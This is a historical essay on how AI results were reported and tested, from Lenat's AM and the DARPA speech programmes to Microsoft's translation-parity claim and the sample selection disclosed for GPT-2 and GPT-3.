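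Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, research on the central nervous system, and "bridge building" between the two, and he was most sceptical of the last. Jackson objected in *Reply to Lam* that this division was useful mainly to Lighthill. Under it, expert systems, which apply if-then rules to specialised problems, would count as automation, so their success could not be used to defend mainstream AI. Jackson had a point, since a critic who puts the successes in a separate category is also selecting the evidence. But the objection does not answer Lighthill's argument about small problems, which applied directly to programs like SHRDLU.

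In April 1976, Drew McDermott criticised his own field in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a paper in the newsletter of a professional society for AI researchers. According to a summary in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the paper criticised, among other things, "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. Winograd's comment that SHRDLU had "some understanding of its own motives" similarly overstates what the program did, because it had a list of goals.

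McDermott also mocked researchers who describe the faults of a program's first version as if that were the same as writing the second. Ireson-Paine, who summarised the paper 33 years later, thought researchers still did this. McDermott said he had made these mistakes himself.

### AM's agenda

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. The AM program started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets and lists. Each was a record with slots for details such as a definition, examples and a numerical rating of its worth. AM used about 250 heuristics to fill in slots, check their contents, suggest new tasks and judge what was interesting.

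The agenda was a list of tasks, such as "fill in examples of sets", with reasons attached to each. AM calculated each task's priority from its reasons and started on the task with the highest priority. It then ran the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to any more general concepts. The result might be some examples, a conjecture, a new concept or further tasks. A typical run took about an hour of computing time and covered some 200 tasks.

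*Results* (1976), a chapter of the thesis, traces one run from sets to number theory. AM had trouble finding examples of equal lists, so it tried to weaken its definition of equality. In Lisp, AM's programming language, such a definition compares the first elements of two lists and then compares the rest in the same way. Without the comparison of first elements, it tests only whether the lists have the same length. A heuristic called Canonize then produced a function f for which

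same-size(x, y) if and only if equal(f(x), f(y)).

The function replaced every element with the symbol T, so that (a b) and (c d) both became (T T). AM created a concept for these collections of T's, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers". Combining these collections is equivalent to addition, since (T T) and (T T T) together give five T's.

AM reached multiplication by several routes, reversed it to find factors, and then grouped numbers by how many divisors they had. Numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. In the examples AM generated, every number had exactly one factorisation into primes. AM had no way of proving anything, so this was only a conjecture, though the user named it "the unique factorization theorem".

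The user named another conjecture after Goldbach, who conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But the trace defines the relevant operation over collections of any size, so AM's conjecture, taken literally, was only that every even number is a sum of primes. This is trivial because every even number is a sum of twos. A footnote to a later step mentions two primes, so the program may have had that restriction, but the trace does not show where it came from.

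In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) used his partial reimplementation of AM to examine the step from lists to numbers. AM had produced collections of T's, and Lenat connected them with quantity when he named them. Haase also found that Canonize could recognise only a few fixed ways of grouping lists and could not work on its own results, so AM used it only once and could not reuse the ability behind its most impressive step.

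### What Lenat disclosed

Lenat told his readers that the trace was "perhaps the best overall run" and that he had left out some of the more boring tasks. He also estimated that the program had produced 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers. The trace includes a false conjecture, that numbers whose product is a perfect square must all be perfect squares (2 × 8 = 16 is a counterexample). He did not give the number of runs. The project used about 500 hours of computing time, enough for several hundred runs, although debugging must have taken some of it.

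The thesis is less consistent about human help. The chapter says that the user gave AM none during its best run, but in the trace the user supplied methods for calculating square roots, factorisations and divisors. AM had already found examples of all three, but slowly, so the help may have mattered more for speed than for the ideas. *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat's draft of a later chapter, says that all the reported discoveries came from "totally unguided runs", but also that a human developer had to complete the very best examples. In one of these, AM defined numbers with unusually many divisors and found a pattern in their factors, and Lenat worked out the theory. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied the same numbers in 1915.

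According to the draft, AM had two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection". Formatting commands in the file appear to exclude this passage and several others, some of them favourable to the program, from the printed version.

*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), a short conference paper by Lenat, overstated AM's results. It claimed that in one hour "AM rediscovers hundreds of common concepts", but in his thesis Lenat counted about 185 new concepts from a run and classed roughly a third of them as losers. Readers could have detected the overclaim by comparing the two publications.

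Lenat also tested how much AM depended on its settings, which few AI researchers did at the time.

| Change to AM | Result |
|---|---|
| All starting concepts given the same worth | Largely the same major discoveries, about three times as slowly |
| Each task picked at random from the top 20 or so | Discoveries about three times as slow, with abrupt changes of topic |
| Tasks picked at random from an unlimited agenda, with equal starting worths | At least a hundred times slower |
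| Concept of equality removed | No numbers, and no exciting new operations |
| Basic geometry concepts added, with no new heuristics | Congruent and similar triangles, and several other simple concepts |

Lenat ran the geometry experiment in response to McDermott, who had pointed out that labelling some rules "operation heuristics" does not make them relevant to every operation. Lenat concluded that the heuristics were general. The experiment is the best evidence of generality in the thesis, but it covers only one new subject, and Lenat chose that subject and wrote its starting concepts. The equality experiment suggests the opposite, because AM never reached arithmetic when Lenat removed one well-placed concept.

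### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

Lenat's colleagues also complained about how he reported his work. In a letter, *Your Paper on Heuristics*, Bobrow (1981) told him that a later paper read "like an ARPA proposal" (an application to the US defence research agency), with so much advertising that it obscured the results.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) published the most thorough public criticism of AM eight years after the thesis, using the program as a case study of AI research based on "large impressive-looking programs" without clearly stated theory. They compared the thesis's description of AM with the rules printed in its appendix, and had to guess how the program itself resolved the differences. They asked, for instance, where AM kept the rules that suggested new tasks, and how a rule could have a condition beginning "After trying to".

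In October 1982, Lenat drafted a point-by-point response to the critique. He accepted that the thesis was sloppy in places and confirmed several of the critics' guesses. The rules for suggesting tasks had moved between parts of the program from month to month. The appendix listed about 243 rules, but the code had about 150, some of them very large, because he had printed single blocks of code as several rules. He insisted that he had described the control structure correctly, and that the thesis could not be too sloppy if the critics had managed to work out the answers. He wrote that he strongly agreed with their general moral and only wished they had dissected someone else's program.

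The difference in the number of rules matters because Lenat had attributed AM's power to many small, general heuristics. A large block of code can contain assumptions that a reader will not find in three short English rules. In the draft, Lenat called the writing and testing of tiny Lisp programs "a fundamental source of power in AM", which gives the heuristics a smaller role.

Lenat developed this idea in a reply written with Brown, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), published in the same issue of the journal as the critique. They argued that the way AM represented concepts was crucial. Many mathematical concepts have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one definition often produces another meaningful concept, as when equality became sameness of length. In other subjects, small changes would mostly produce nonsense unless someone first designed a suitable language.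 If so, AM's success depended on a lucky match between Lisp and elementary mathematics, and its trace was a poor guide to how the method would perform in other subjects.

This was the second of Lenat's three explanations. He had first blamed AM's inability to invent new heuristics, and in 1987 he and Edward Feigenbaum blamed its lack of common knowledge about the world. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three. He suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts led to interesting mathematics so often that the heuristics hardly mattered. Wei-Min Shen of Carnegie Mellon University had already found addition, multiplication, square roots and many of AM's other concepts by trying combinations without such heuristics. Dietterich called AM a success as a program but "a methodological failure".

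Haase was more generous, noting that AI researchers usually abandoned a project after showing a few examples, whereas Lenat had gone back to investigate why AM had stopped making progress. Even so, Ritchie (1991) found in *Learning from am* that very little later research had built on AM's apparent breakthrough.

### The source code

Lenat's thesis gave the location of AM's files on a Stanford computer and joked about how to "steal" them, so people with access to that machine could have checked his account. He was much more protective of EURISKO, AM's successor, which could also modify its own heuristics. EURISKO became famous for designing fleets that won a national tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller* two years in a row. Lenat disclosed that he reviewed its runs about every twelve hours, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited the win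 about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

Lenat later said he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. In November 2023, shortly after his death, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame searched for the file names printed in Lenat's thesis and found both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password during his lifetime.

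By 2024 another programmer had EURISKO running again "with almost no changes". seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions that anyone can use to start the program, but includes no record of what it discovers. So far the rerun has shown only that the code works. Reruns of the Logic Theorist exposed errors that were not visible in its printed proofs, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of AM. Researchers could rerun AM to measure how often it reaches numbers and primes when nobody supplies methods or names, and whether it does so from other starting concepts. They would still not know how many runs Lenat made before he chose one to print.

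## Speech recognition and translation: shared tests on unseen data

Lenat ran AM himself and chose which run to print. Most speech researchers were just as free to choose their own evidence until the mid-1980s, when their main American funder began testing every team on the same new recordings. Translation researchers later adopted this method. It removed several ways for researchers to select their evidence, but in 2018 Microsoft still drew too broad a conclusion from a test on unseen text.

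### Pierce's letter

In October 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired ALPAC, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He thought the field attracted money because it was glamorous. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he wrote. He also thought most people who built speech recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

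Pierce also made a technical argument, which Furui (2015) summarises in *Whither Speech Recognition?*. People hear much less of what others say than they think, and fill in the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, for example, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He accepted that machines could recognise words from small vocabularies, spoken by a few people, about 95% of the time, but saw no economic use for this. He also complained that researchers were gaining experience without doing experiments.

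The forecast was proved wrong in 1997, when Dragon Systems sold a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary that relied on statistics and had nothing like a native speaker's understanding. The complaint about experiments was harder to answer, because each laboratory chose its own words, speakers and measure of success. According to Furui, the letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Laboratories for several years.

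### The ARPA programme and Harpy

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who directed computing research at the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA), started a five-year programme on speech understanding with $3 million a year. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that he acted against the advice of a committee that Pierce chaired. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, led by Allen Newell, a co-creator of the Logic Theorist, recommended 1,000 words, cooperative speakers, a quiet room and a restricted subject.

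They also set numerical limits, which Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives as a semantic error rate below 10% and about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. A semantic error is a misunderstanding that would make the system do the wrong thing, so a wrong word that did not affect the request did not count. Newell's group also asked for public test data. Without it, they wrote, "it will never be possible to understand the claims or their basis" (quoted in KubeDojo's online history, *The DARPA SUR Program*).

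Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, where his student Bruce Lowerre built the most successful system, Harpy. Before Harpy was used, a separate program built a network of about 15,000 nodes from the permitted grammar, the pronunciations of the words and rules for how sounds change between words. Every complete path through the network was a permitted sentence.

Harpy divided a recording into short segments and compared each one with the nodes it could reach next, keeping a running score for each path. After each segment it dropped any path that scored too far below the best one, a technique called beam search. It usually had to check only about 3% of the nodes. This made Harpy fast, but it could not recognise a sentence outside its grammar, even one made entirely of words in its vocabulary.

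The contractors demonstrated their systems in September 1976. Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation (SDC) had each built one, and Carnegie Mellon had built two. In the table, the branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point in a sentence.

| System | Task | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
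| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | Document retrieval | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon), simpler grammar | Document retrieval | 22 | 1 | 33 | 9% |
| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | Document retrieval | 22 | 1 | 46 | 26% |
| HWIM (BBN) | Travel planning | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC's system | Data retrieval | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% |

Harpy met the target. It misunderstood 5% of the sentences, about nine out of 184. If the sentences were independent, its true error rate was probably between 2% and 9%. Hearsay-II's 9% is only two sentences out of 22, which is consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 29%. Reddy reports 16% for Hearsay-II with the simpler grammar, on about 100 sentences from its training data.

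Harpy's accuracy also depends on whether one counts sentences or words. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary by the programme's steering committee, gives 91% sentence accuracy, while Reddy reports errors in 3% of words. Roughly one sentence in eleven contained a mistake, but many of the mistakes did not change the request.

Reddy also published some evidence of how well Harpy worked for new speakers, though only for strings of digits, a vocabulary of ten words. Harpy got 2% of the digits wrong when Carnegie Mellon had fitted its sound templates to the speaker. With one set of templates for everyone, the error rate rose to 7% across twenty speakers, ten of them new to the system, and to 11% over the telephone.

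### The dispute over the 1976 tests

Reddy described the programme as one of the few cases where a five-year prediction in AI came true on time and within budget. The National Research Council, however, found that nobody had worked out the details of testing at the start, and that some researchers and DARPA managers thought the programme had missed its objectives. DARPA ended it without funding the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned.

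The targets specified vocabulary size but let each laboratory choose its task and grammar. BBN's system had to choose among about six times as many words at each point as Harpy did, so nobody could tell how much of Harpy's advantage came from better recognition. Accounts differ on how restrictive Harpy's grammar was, and some say it allowed about 10 words at each point. In 1983 IBM researchers proposed a better measure of difficulty, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a recogniser must choose among at each step.

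The targets also allowed "slight" tuning to each speaker. Harpy needed 20 to 30 training sentences per person, and later accounts differ on whether that was slight.

J. C. R. Licklider, who had advised Roberts alongside Newell, recalled that the programme met its main objectives but never produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Harpy's funder still wanted a better demonstration even though the system had met a published numerical target, at a time when few AI projects had one.

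### Wayne and the common-task evaluations

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984. Because of the dispute over Harpy, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance this time. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) gives much of the credit to Charles Wayne, the DARPA programme manager who made evaluation central to the research. Church calls Wayne's idea "glamour-and-deceit-proof", echoing Pierce's letter, and argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

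The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, ran the evaluations every year. All teams received the same transcribed recordings for training. NIST withheld other recordings until a fixed date, then sent them out without transcripts. The teams returned their systems' output by a deadline, and NIST scored every entry with the same program and reported all the results.

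A team could therefore no longer leave out a bad result or decide afterwards what counted as success. It could still try many versions of its system beforehand, but it had to pick one without seeing the test answers. The teams usually ran their systems on their own computers, so NIST had to trust them not to transcribe anything by hand.

The standard score was the word error rate. A program lines up the system's output with a human transcript, called the reference, in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and then calculates

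word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "please show me the latest paper on speech" and the system prints "please show the latest papers on speech today". It left out "me", replaced "paper" with "papers" and added "today". That makes three errors against eight reference words, a word error rate of 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds enough words.

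The formula gives every word the same weight, so writing "papers" for "paper" counts as much as leaving out "not". An average can also hide large differences between speakers. A 2015 tutorial at the AI conference IJCAI noted that error rates tend to be lower for native speakers and for men. It suggested also reporting the share of people for whom the rate stays below a chosen limit.

In a 2015 lecture, *Reproducible Research and the Common Task Method*, the University of Pennsylvania linguist Mark Liberman agreed that the evaluations let funding start because they protected sponsors from glamour and deceit. He added that funding continued because sponsors could see scores improve each year. Researchers could also use the automatic scoring every day, and they learned from each other because everyone had worked on the same data. Many disliked the method at first, and Liberman remembered the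 complaint that it was "like being in first grade again".

### Whether the tests restrained claims

The evidence that shared tests prevented overclaiming is indirect, because we can't observe how the 1980s would have gone without Wayne. One sign is that researchers in the field published unflattering comparisons. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, used six shared collections of speech to compare the best systems with human listeners. The machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear recordings of people reading aloud. Lippmann worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which built speech recognisers. Without shared recordings, a reader could have blamed such a gap on the choice of sentences.

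The scores did much less to restrain forecasts. At a meeting on speech technology in the early 1990s, two papers argued that machines' error rates were only ten times those of humans and that steady improvement would close the gap. Stephen Levinson of Bell Laboratories disagreed, and in *Speech Recognition Technology* he called for "a revolution in our thinking" and more basic research. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) cites surveys that asked speech experts when various goals would be reached. In both 1997 and 2003, the experts thought most of the goals were about a decade away.

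Critics also argued that the tests narrowed research. According to the National Research Council, annual evaluations led every team to adopt the most successful techniques quickly, which spread good ideas but may have reduced the variety of approaches. Research on written language changed in a similar way. Very few papers at the main computational linguistics conference were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were ten years later. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, recalls that he and the other advocates of statistics had only wanted "a seat at the table".

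Shared tests were only one cause of that change, since researchers also had far more text and computing power by 2000. Shared tests can also help an unfashionable method, because a good score is hard to dismiss. Church and Liberman think shared benchmarks later helped neural networks in this way, after years when most researchers couldn't check whether the idea was any good. On balance, the complaint is more convincing about what happens once a method is dominant. Church and Liberman themselves worry that the literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard", in which papers report better numbers and explain less.

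They also write that evaluators often draw the training and test data from the same source, but customers say things that neither contains, so a system can do much worse in use than on a fairly run test. NIST could stop a team from choosing its own test sentences, but the result still applied only to speech like that in the recordings.

### Microsoft's parity claim

Comparing a system with people adds another difficulty, because the result also depends on which people are chosen. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in transcribing telephone conversations. Its word error rate on a NIST test from 2000 was 5.9%, the same as that of professional transcribers. A few months later IBM researchers had the same recordings transcribed more carefully and put the human error rate at 5.1%.

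In March 2018 Microsoft made a similar claim about translating news from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) reports a test on 2,001 sentences from WMT, an annual translation contest that began in 2006. Microsoft held these sentences out of training, but the contest had published them in 2017 and Microsoft ran the comparison itself. The test therefore lacked the outside referee and fixed date of a common-task evaluation.

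Bilingual crowd workers compared each English sentence with the Chinese original and scored it from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, while new human translations that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5. The researchers had defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference, so the result met their definition. That definition is generous because careless judges or a small sample also make a significant difference harder to find.

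The contest's original human translations averaged only 62.1. The gap between the two sets of human translations was therefore about thirteen times the gap between the machine and the better set. If Microsoft had used only the original set, its system would have outscored the human translators in the same experiment.

### Whole documents, expert judges and original Chinese

Microsoft published its translations, so other researchers could test the claim on the same output. Two university groups had done so by August 2018, five months after the announcement.

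In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and the commissioned human translation. Some judged how accurately each version conveyed the Chinese, and others judged only how well the English read. The translators saw either single sentences or whole articles.

| Judged on | Text shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
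|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the translators rated the accuracy of single sentences, the machine's lead was not statistically significant, so this part of the experiment agrees with Microsoft's. When they rated whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. They also preferred the human version's English, both in single sentences and in whole articles.

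One article was about a service that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A judge who sees one sentence at a time may accept any of these names, but a reader of the whole article would think it was about several services.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the test sentences came from English news stories translated into Chinese for the contest's organisers. Microsoft's system was in effect translating these back into English. This is easier than translating original Chinese writing, because translated text tends to be simpler and to keep some of the structure of the language it came from.

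The researchers showed two professional translators and three other bilingual people the sentences in context and asked them to rank translations by Microsoft's system, a human and Google's public system. They converted the rankings into scores, and only the differences between the scores are meaningful.

| Original language of the text | Human translation | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
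| Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |

The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's on text originally written in Chinese, but the difference was not significant on text originally written in English. The apparent parity thus depended partly on news sentences that had been translated into Chinese from English.

The results also depended on who the judges were. The professional translators agreed with each other about twice as often, after allowing for chance, as the other judges did, and distinguished human from machine translations more clearly. Toral and colleagues also found mistakes in the human translations, some of which suggested that their translators were not very experienced. Microsoft had therefore compared its system with a weaker standard than "human parity" implies.

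Microsoft's system was far ahead of Google's public one in the same rankings, and its result for isolated sentences largely held up. Microsoft overclaimed by extending that result to news translation, since people read news as whole articles, but none of this means that it cheated. The correction was fast compared with the twelve years between the Georgetown demonstration and ALPAC's report, mainly because Microsoft had released the evidence. In 2019, WMT began using only test texts originally written in the source language.

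### WMT in 2025 and 2026

By 2024 the contest's texts had become too easy for the best systems. Human judges now mark the errors in each translation, then score it from 0 to 100. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system for each language in the 2024 contest almost always scored at least 90, and that the top systems made hardly any errors when translating English into Spanish. A company could have quoted such scores accurately and still misled customers whose documents were harder to translate.

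*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The organisers of the 2025 contest looked for more complex texts, partly with a program that predicts how hard a passage will be to translate. They also gave the systems whole documents and hired professional annotators, adopting most of what Microsoft's critics had asked for. Picking difficult passages makes it easier to tell good systems apart, but the scores no longer estimate how well a system translates ordinary text.

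The 2025 contest also showed how a company can use a shared test too early. In August the organisers released a provisional ranking based on automatic scores, to help teams write their papers. The official ranking was to come from human judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the provisional ranking might favour systems that use best-of-n selection, generating several translations and using a scoring program to pick one. This is a legitimate way to improve a translation, but if the contest uses a similar scoring program, the system may be choosing whichever translation that program scores highest, even if it isn't the best one.

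In September, before the results of the human evaluation were out, the Chinese company Tencent advertised that its Hunyuan translation model had come first in 30 of 31 language pairs. Human judges later evaluated only about half of the contest's language pairs, so they could not have confirmed the whole claim.

For the next contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obvious failures, without first using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones. The judges would compare competing translations directly. According to WMT's instructions for a related task, any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or a program had selected. Matching such a reference would not show that a company's system had matched an independent human translator.

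The organisers are also less independent of the competitors than NIST was. Tom Kocmi, first author of both 2025 reports, works for Cohere, a Canadian AI company that enters the contest, and other organisers work for Google and Microsoft. Scoring by many human annotators limits any one company's influence over the results, but company staff still help choose the texts and rules.

Cohere's own paper, *North Small Translate* (2026), gives an early indication of how much harder the new texts are. Annotators marked the errors that one strong system made on the 2024 and 2026 test sets. For widely used languages, the 2024 set was "nearly solved", while the 2026 set was much harder, though its software texts were the easiest part. The two evaluations used different annotators and differed in some scoring details, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Errors on the 2024 set had become so rare that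 differences in a popular automatic score mostly reflected which words the scoring program rated higher.

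## GPT-2 and GPT-3: saying how many samples were tried

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening with a page of plausible prose. OpenAI picked the published samples by hand, but it also reported how many attempts each one took, which Lenat had not done for AM's best run. These numbers mattered more than usual because OpenAI withheld the full model, citing the risk of misuse. Apart from a few journalists with temporary access, readers had to judge GPT-2 by what OpenAI chose to publish.

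### Why one prompt gives good and bad text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next one. Given some text, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. T, the temperature, controls how random the draw is. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. OpenAI drew its samples from only the 40 most probable tokens, a method called top-k sampling, which keeps out the strangest choices.

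Each draw becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one unlucky draw can spoil everything after it. Suppose, for illustration, that each draw has a 0.5% chance of sending the text off course. A 200-token passage would then stay on course 37% of the time (0.995^200), and a 400-token one only 13% of the time.

### The captions

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented eight samples. In the captions, OpenAI gave these numbers of tries:

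| Subject of the prompt | Tries |
|---|---|
| Theft of nuclear material from a train | 1 |
| A description of GPT-2 itself | 1 |
| A battle from *The Lord of the Rings* | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| English-speaking unicorns in the Andes | 10 |
| John F. Kennedy's speech after returning as a robot | 25 |
| Why recycling is bad for the world | 25 |

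The reported tries add up to 70 for eight samples. This doesn't mean GPT-2 succeeded 11% of the time, because OpenAI did not explain when it stopped generating samples. "First try" suggests that someone stopped at the first good result, while the round numbers suggest that someone picked a favourite from a batch. A batch of 25 may have contained several good essays or only one.

The captions also left out any prompts that OpenAI tried and dropped. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" in choosing the samples, but believed they were "not too unrepresentative". It said GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and could do poorly on technical ones. It did not say how many samples it based that estimate on, or who decided what was reasonable.

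### What "best of ten" implies

The unicorn caption does not include the success rate that the best-of-n formula needs, but the number of tries is enough to work out where the printed story ranks. If OpenAI printed the best of its ten stories, an eleventh generated from the same prompt would have a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of beating it, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. For the recycling essay, the chance is 1 in 26, or about 4%.

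The number of attempts doesn't show how much worse a typical story would be. If half the attempts were reasonable, OpenAI had about five passable stories and printed the best of them. If only one of the ten was usable, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A reader would need the other nine stories to tell these cases apart.

OpenAI did publish unselected text, though not those nine stories. In the notes to its code, *gpt-2*, it pointed readers to a file of samples that the full model had written without a prompt. A reader in the Tildes forum thread *Better language models and their implications* counted 500 of them and found some "definitely not nearly as good" as those in the announcement, but still extremely impressive. The comparison slightly understates GPT-2's quality, because OpenAI had made these samples without the top-k limit. In May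 2019 OpenAI released 250,000 random samples from each of four sizes of the model, and another 250,000 from each with the limit, so anyone could measure how often GPT-2 repeated itself or became incoherent. OpenAI released the full model that November, so readers could then run the unicorn prompt themselves.

How much the typical sample matters depends on how the model is used. A propagandist can generate ten articles and publish only the best, so the best of ten is a reasonable guide to the danger that worried OpenAI. A company that sends every output straight to its customers needs to know how good the rest are too.

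### What newspapers did with the numbers

Cockburn (2019) reported in the *Independent* article *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* that the unicorn story had taken ten attempts, and quoted the 50% estimate in full. Other outlets printed the story without mentioning the ten attempts. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* applied the 50% to "more conversational writing" in general. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (2019) shortened the estimate to a statement that GPT-2 "works only about half the time". A reader of either article would have assumed that a story like the unicorn one took about two attempts.

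The recycling essay, one of the two samples with the most tries, was chosen from 25. It also impressed people, though it repeats itself and blames recycling for obesity. In *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019), David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, called it "really well-reasoned". Dario Amodei, then the research director, added that such a result came only "a small fraction of the time". The Next Web's *OpenAI's new language bot is scary good at predicting text* (2019) called part of the essay "smart stuff" and mentioned only "a few tries" in its text.

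Leaving out the number of tries could also make GPT-2 look worse than it was. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, printed the train story without mentioning that it was a first try. Vincent, whose publication had tested the model, best described its ordinary output. He wrote that the text was usually easy to identify as non-human and tended to stray off topic.

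The disclosure therefore reached people who read the announcement, but only some of those who read coverage of it. A number in a caption is easy to lose when someone copies the text below it. It also competed for attention with a more exciting story about danger. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* judged that most of the reporting had been "quite deep" but the headlines had not, and partly blamed OpenAI for mixing news of one system with a general discussion of risk.

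### GPT-3 and the news test

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), went beyond counting tries and measured how convincing the model's text was when it had not been hand-picked.

OpenAI's researchers took the headlines and subheadings of 25 articles from the news site newser.com that weren't in the training data. GPT-3 and seven smaller models each wrote an article of about 200 words for each headline, after seeing three real articles as examples. A program chose and formatted the outputs "to prevent human cherry-picking". About 80 Americans per model then read a mixture of human and machine articles and judged which were which. Another group read articles from a deliberately bad model, to check that participants were paying attention.

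| Source of the machine articles | Length | Correct judgements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | About 200 words | 86% | 83–90% |
| Smallest GPT-3 model | About 200 words | 76% | 72–80% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | About 200 words | 55% | 52–58% |
| Full GPT-3 | About 200 words | 52% | 49–54% |
| Deliberately bad model | About 500 words | 88% | 84–91% |
| Full GPT-3 | About 500 words | 52% | 48–57% |

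Guessing would give 50%, and the figures exclude "I don't know" answers. The longer articles came from a second experiment with 12 Reuters stories. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of later research, reports that training people helps little, with accuracy at about 55% even after specialised instructions and examples.

The GPT-3 paper prints a hand-picked article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, but labels it as the one that fooled readers most. Only 12% correctly identified it as machine-written. The paper also prints the article that readers found easiest to identify, at 61%, and gives the average, so readers can judge how typical each example is.

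The test measured whether articles could pass as human-written, which even false articles can do. GPT-3 had no access to information about the events behind the headlines, and the researchers noted that factual errors could reveal that a model had written the text. They had also chosen the headlines "arbitrarily", which guards against cherry-picking less well than random selection, and flaws are easier to miss in short news articles.

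OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic on 2,000 random problems of each kind. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. A demonstration limited to a few two-digit sums could have shown a perfect record.

### Ranked and "uncurated" pictures

Image researchers had the same problem, since their models also start from random numbers. In 2018 researchers at Nvidia printed a grid of invented faces from their StyleGAN model and labelled it "uncurated", meaning that nobody had picked the faces. They also disclosed a setting that keeps images closer to the average face, which removes many failures but also reduces variety. Readers therefore need to know the settings even when the outputs are uncurated.

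OpenAI took a different approach in January 2021 with DALL-E, which made pictures from captions. For most of the examples in the announcement, DALL-E generated 512 candidates, and a second model, CLIP, scored how well each fitted the caption. OpenAI showed the top 32. No person had picked them, but they were still the 6% that CLIP scored highest, and OpenAI acknowledged that the ranking could improve quality dramatically. Automatic ranking is easier to defend than picking by hand because a developer can build it into the product. The pictures were fair evidence of what DALL-E and CLIP could produce together from 512 attempts, but not of what DALL-E would produce in one.

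### Marcus and Davis's list of failures

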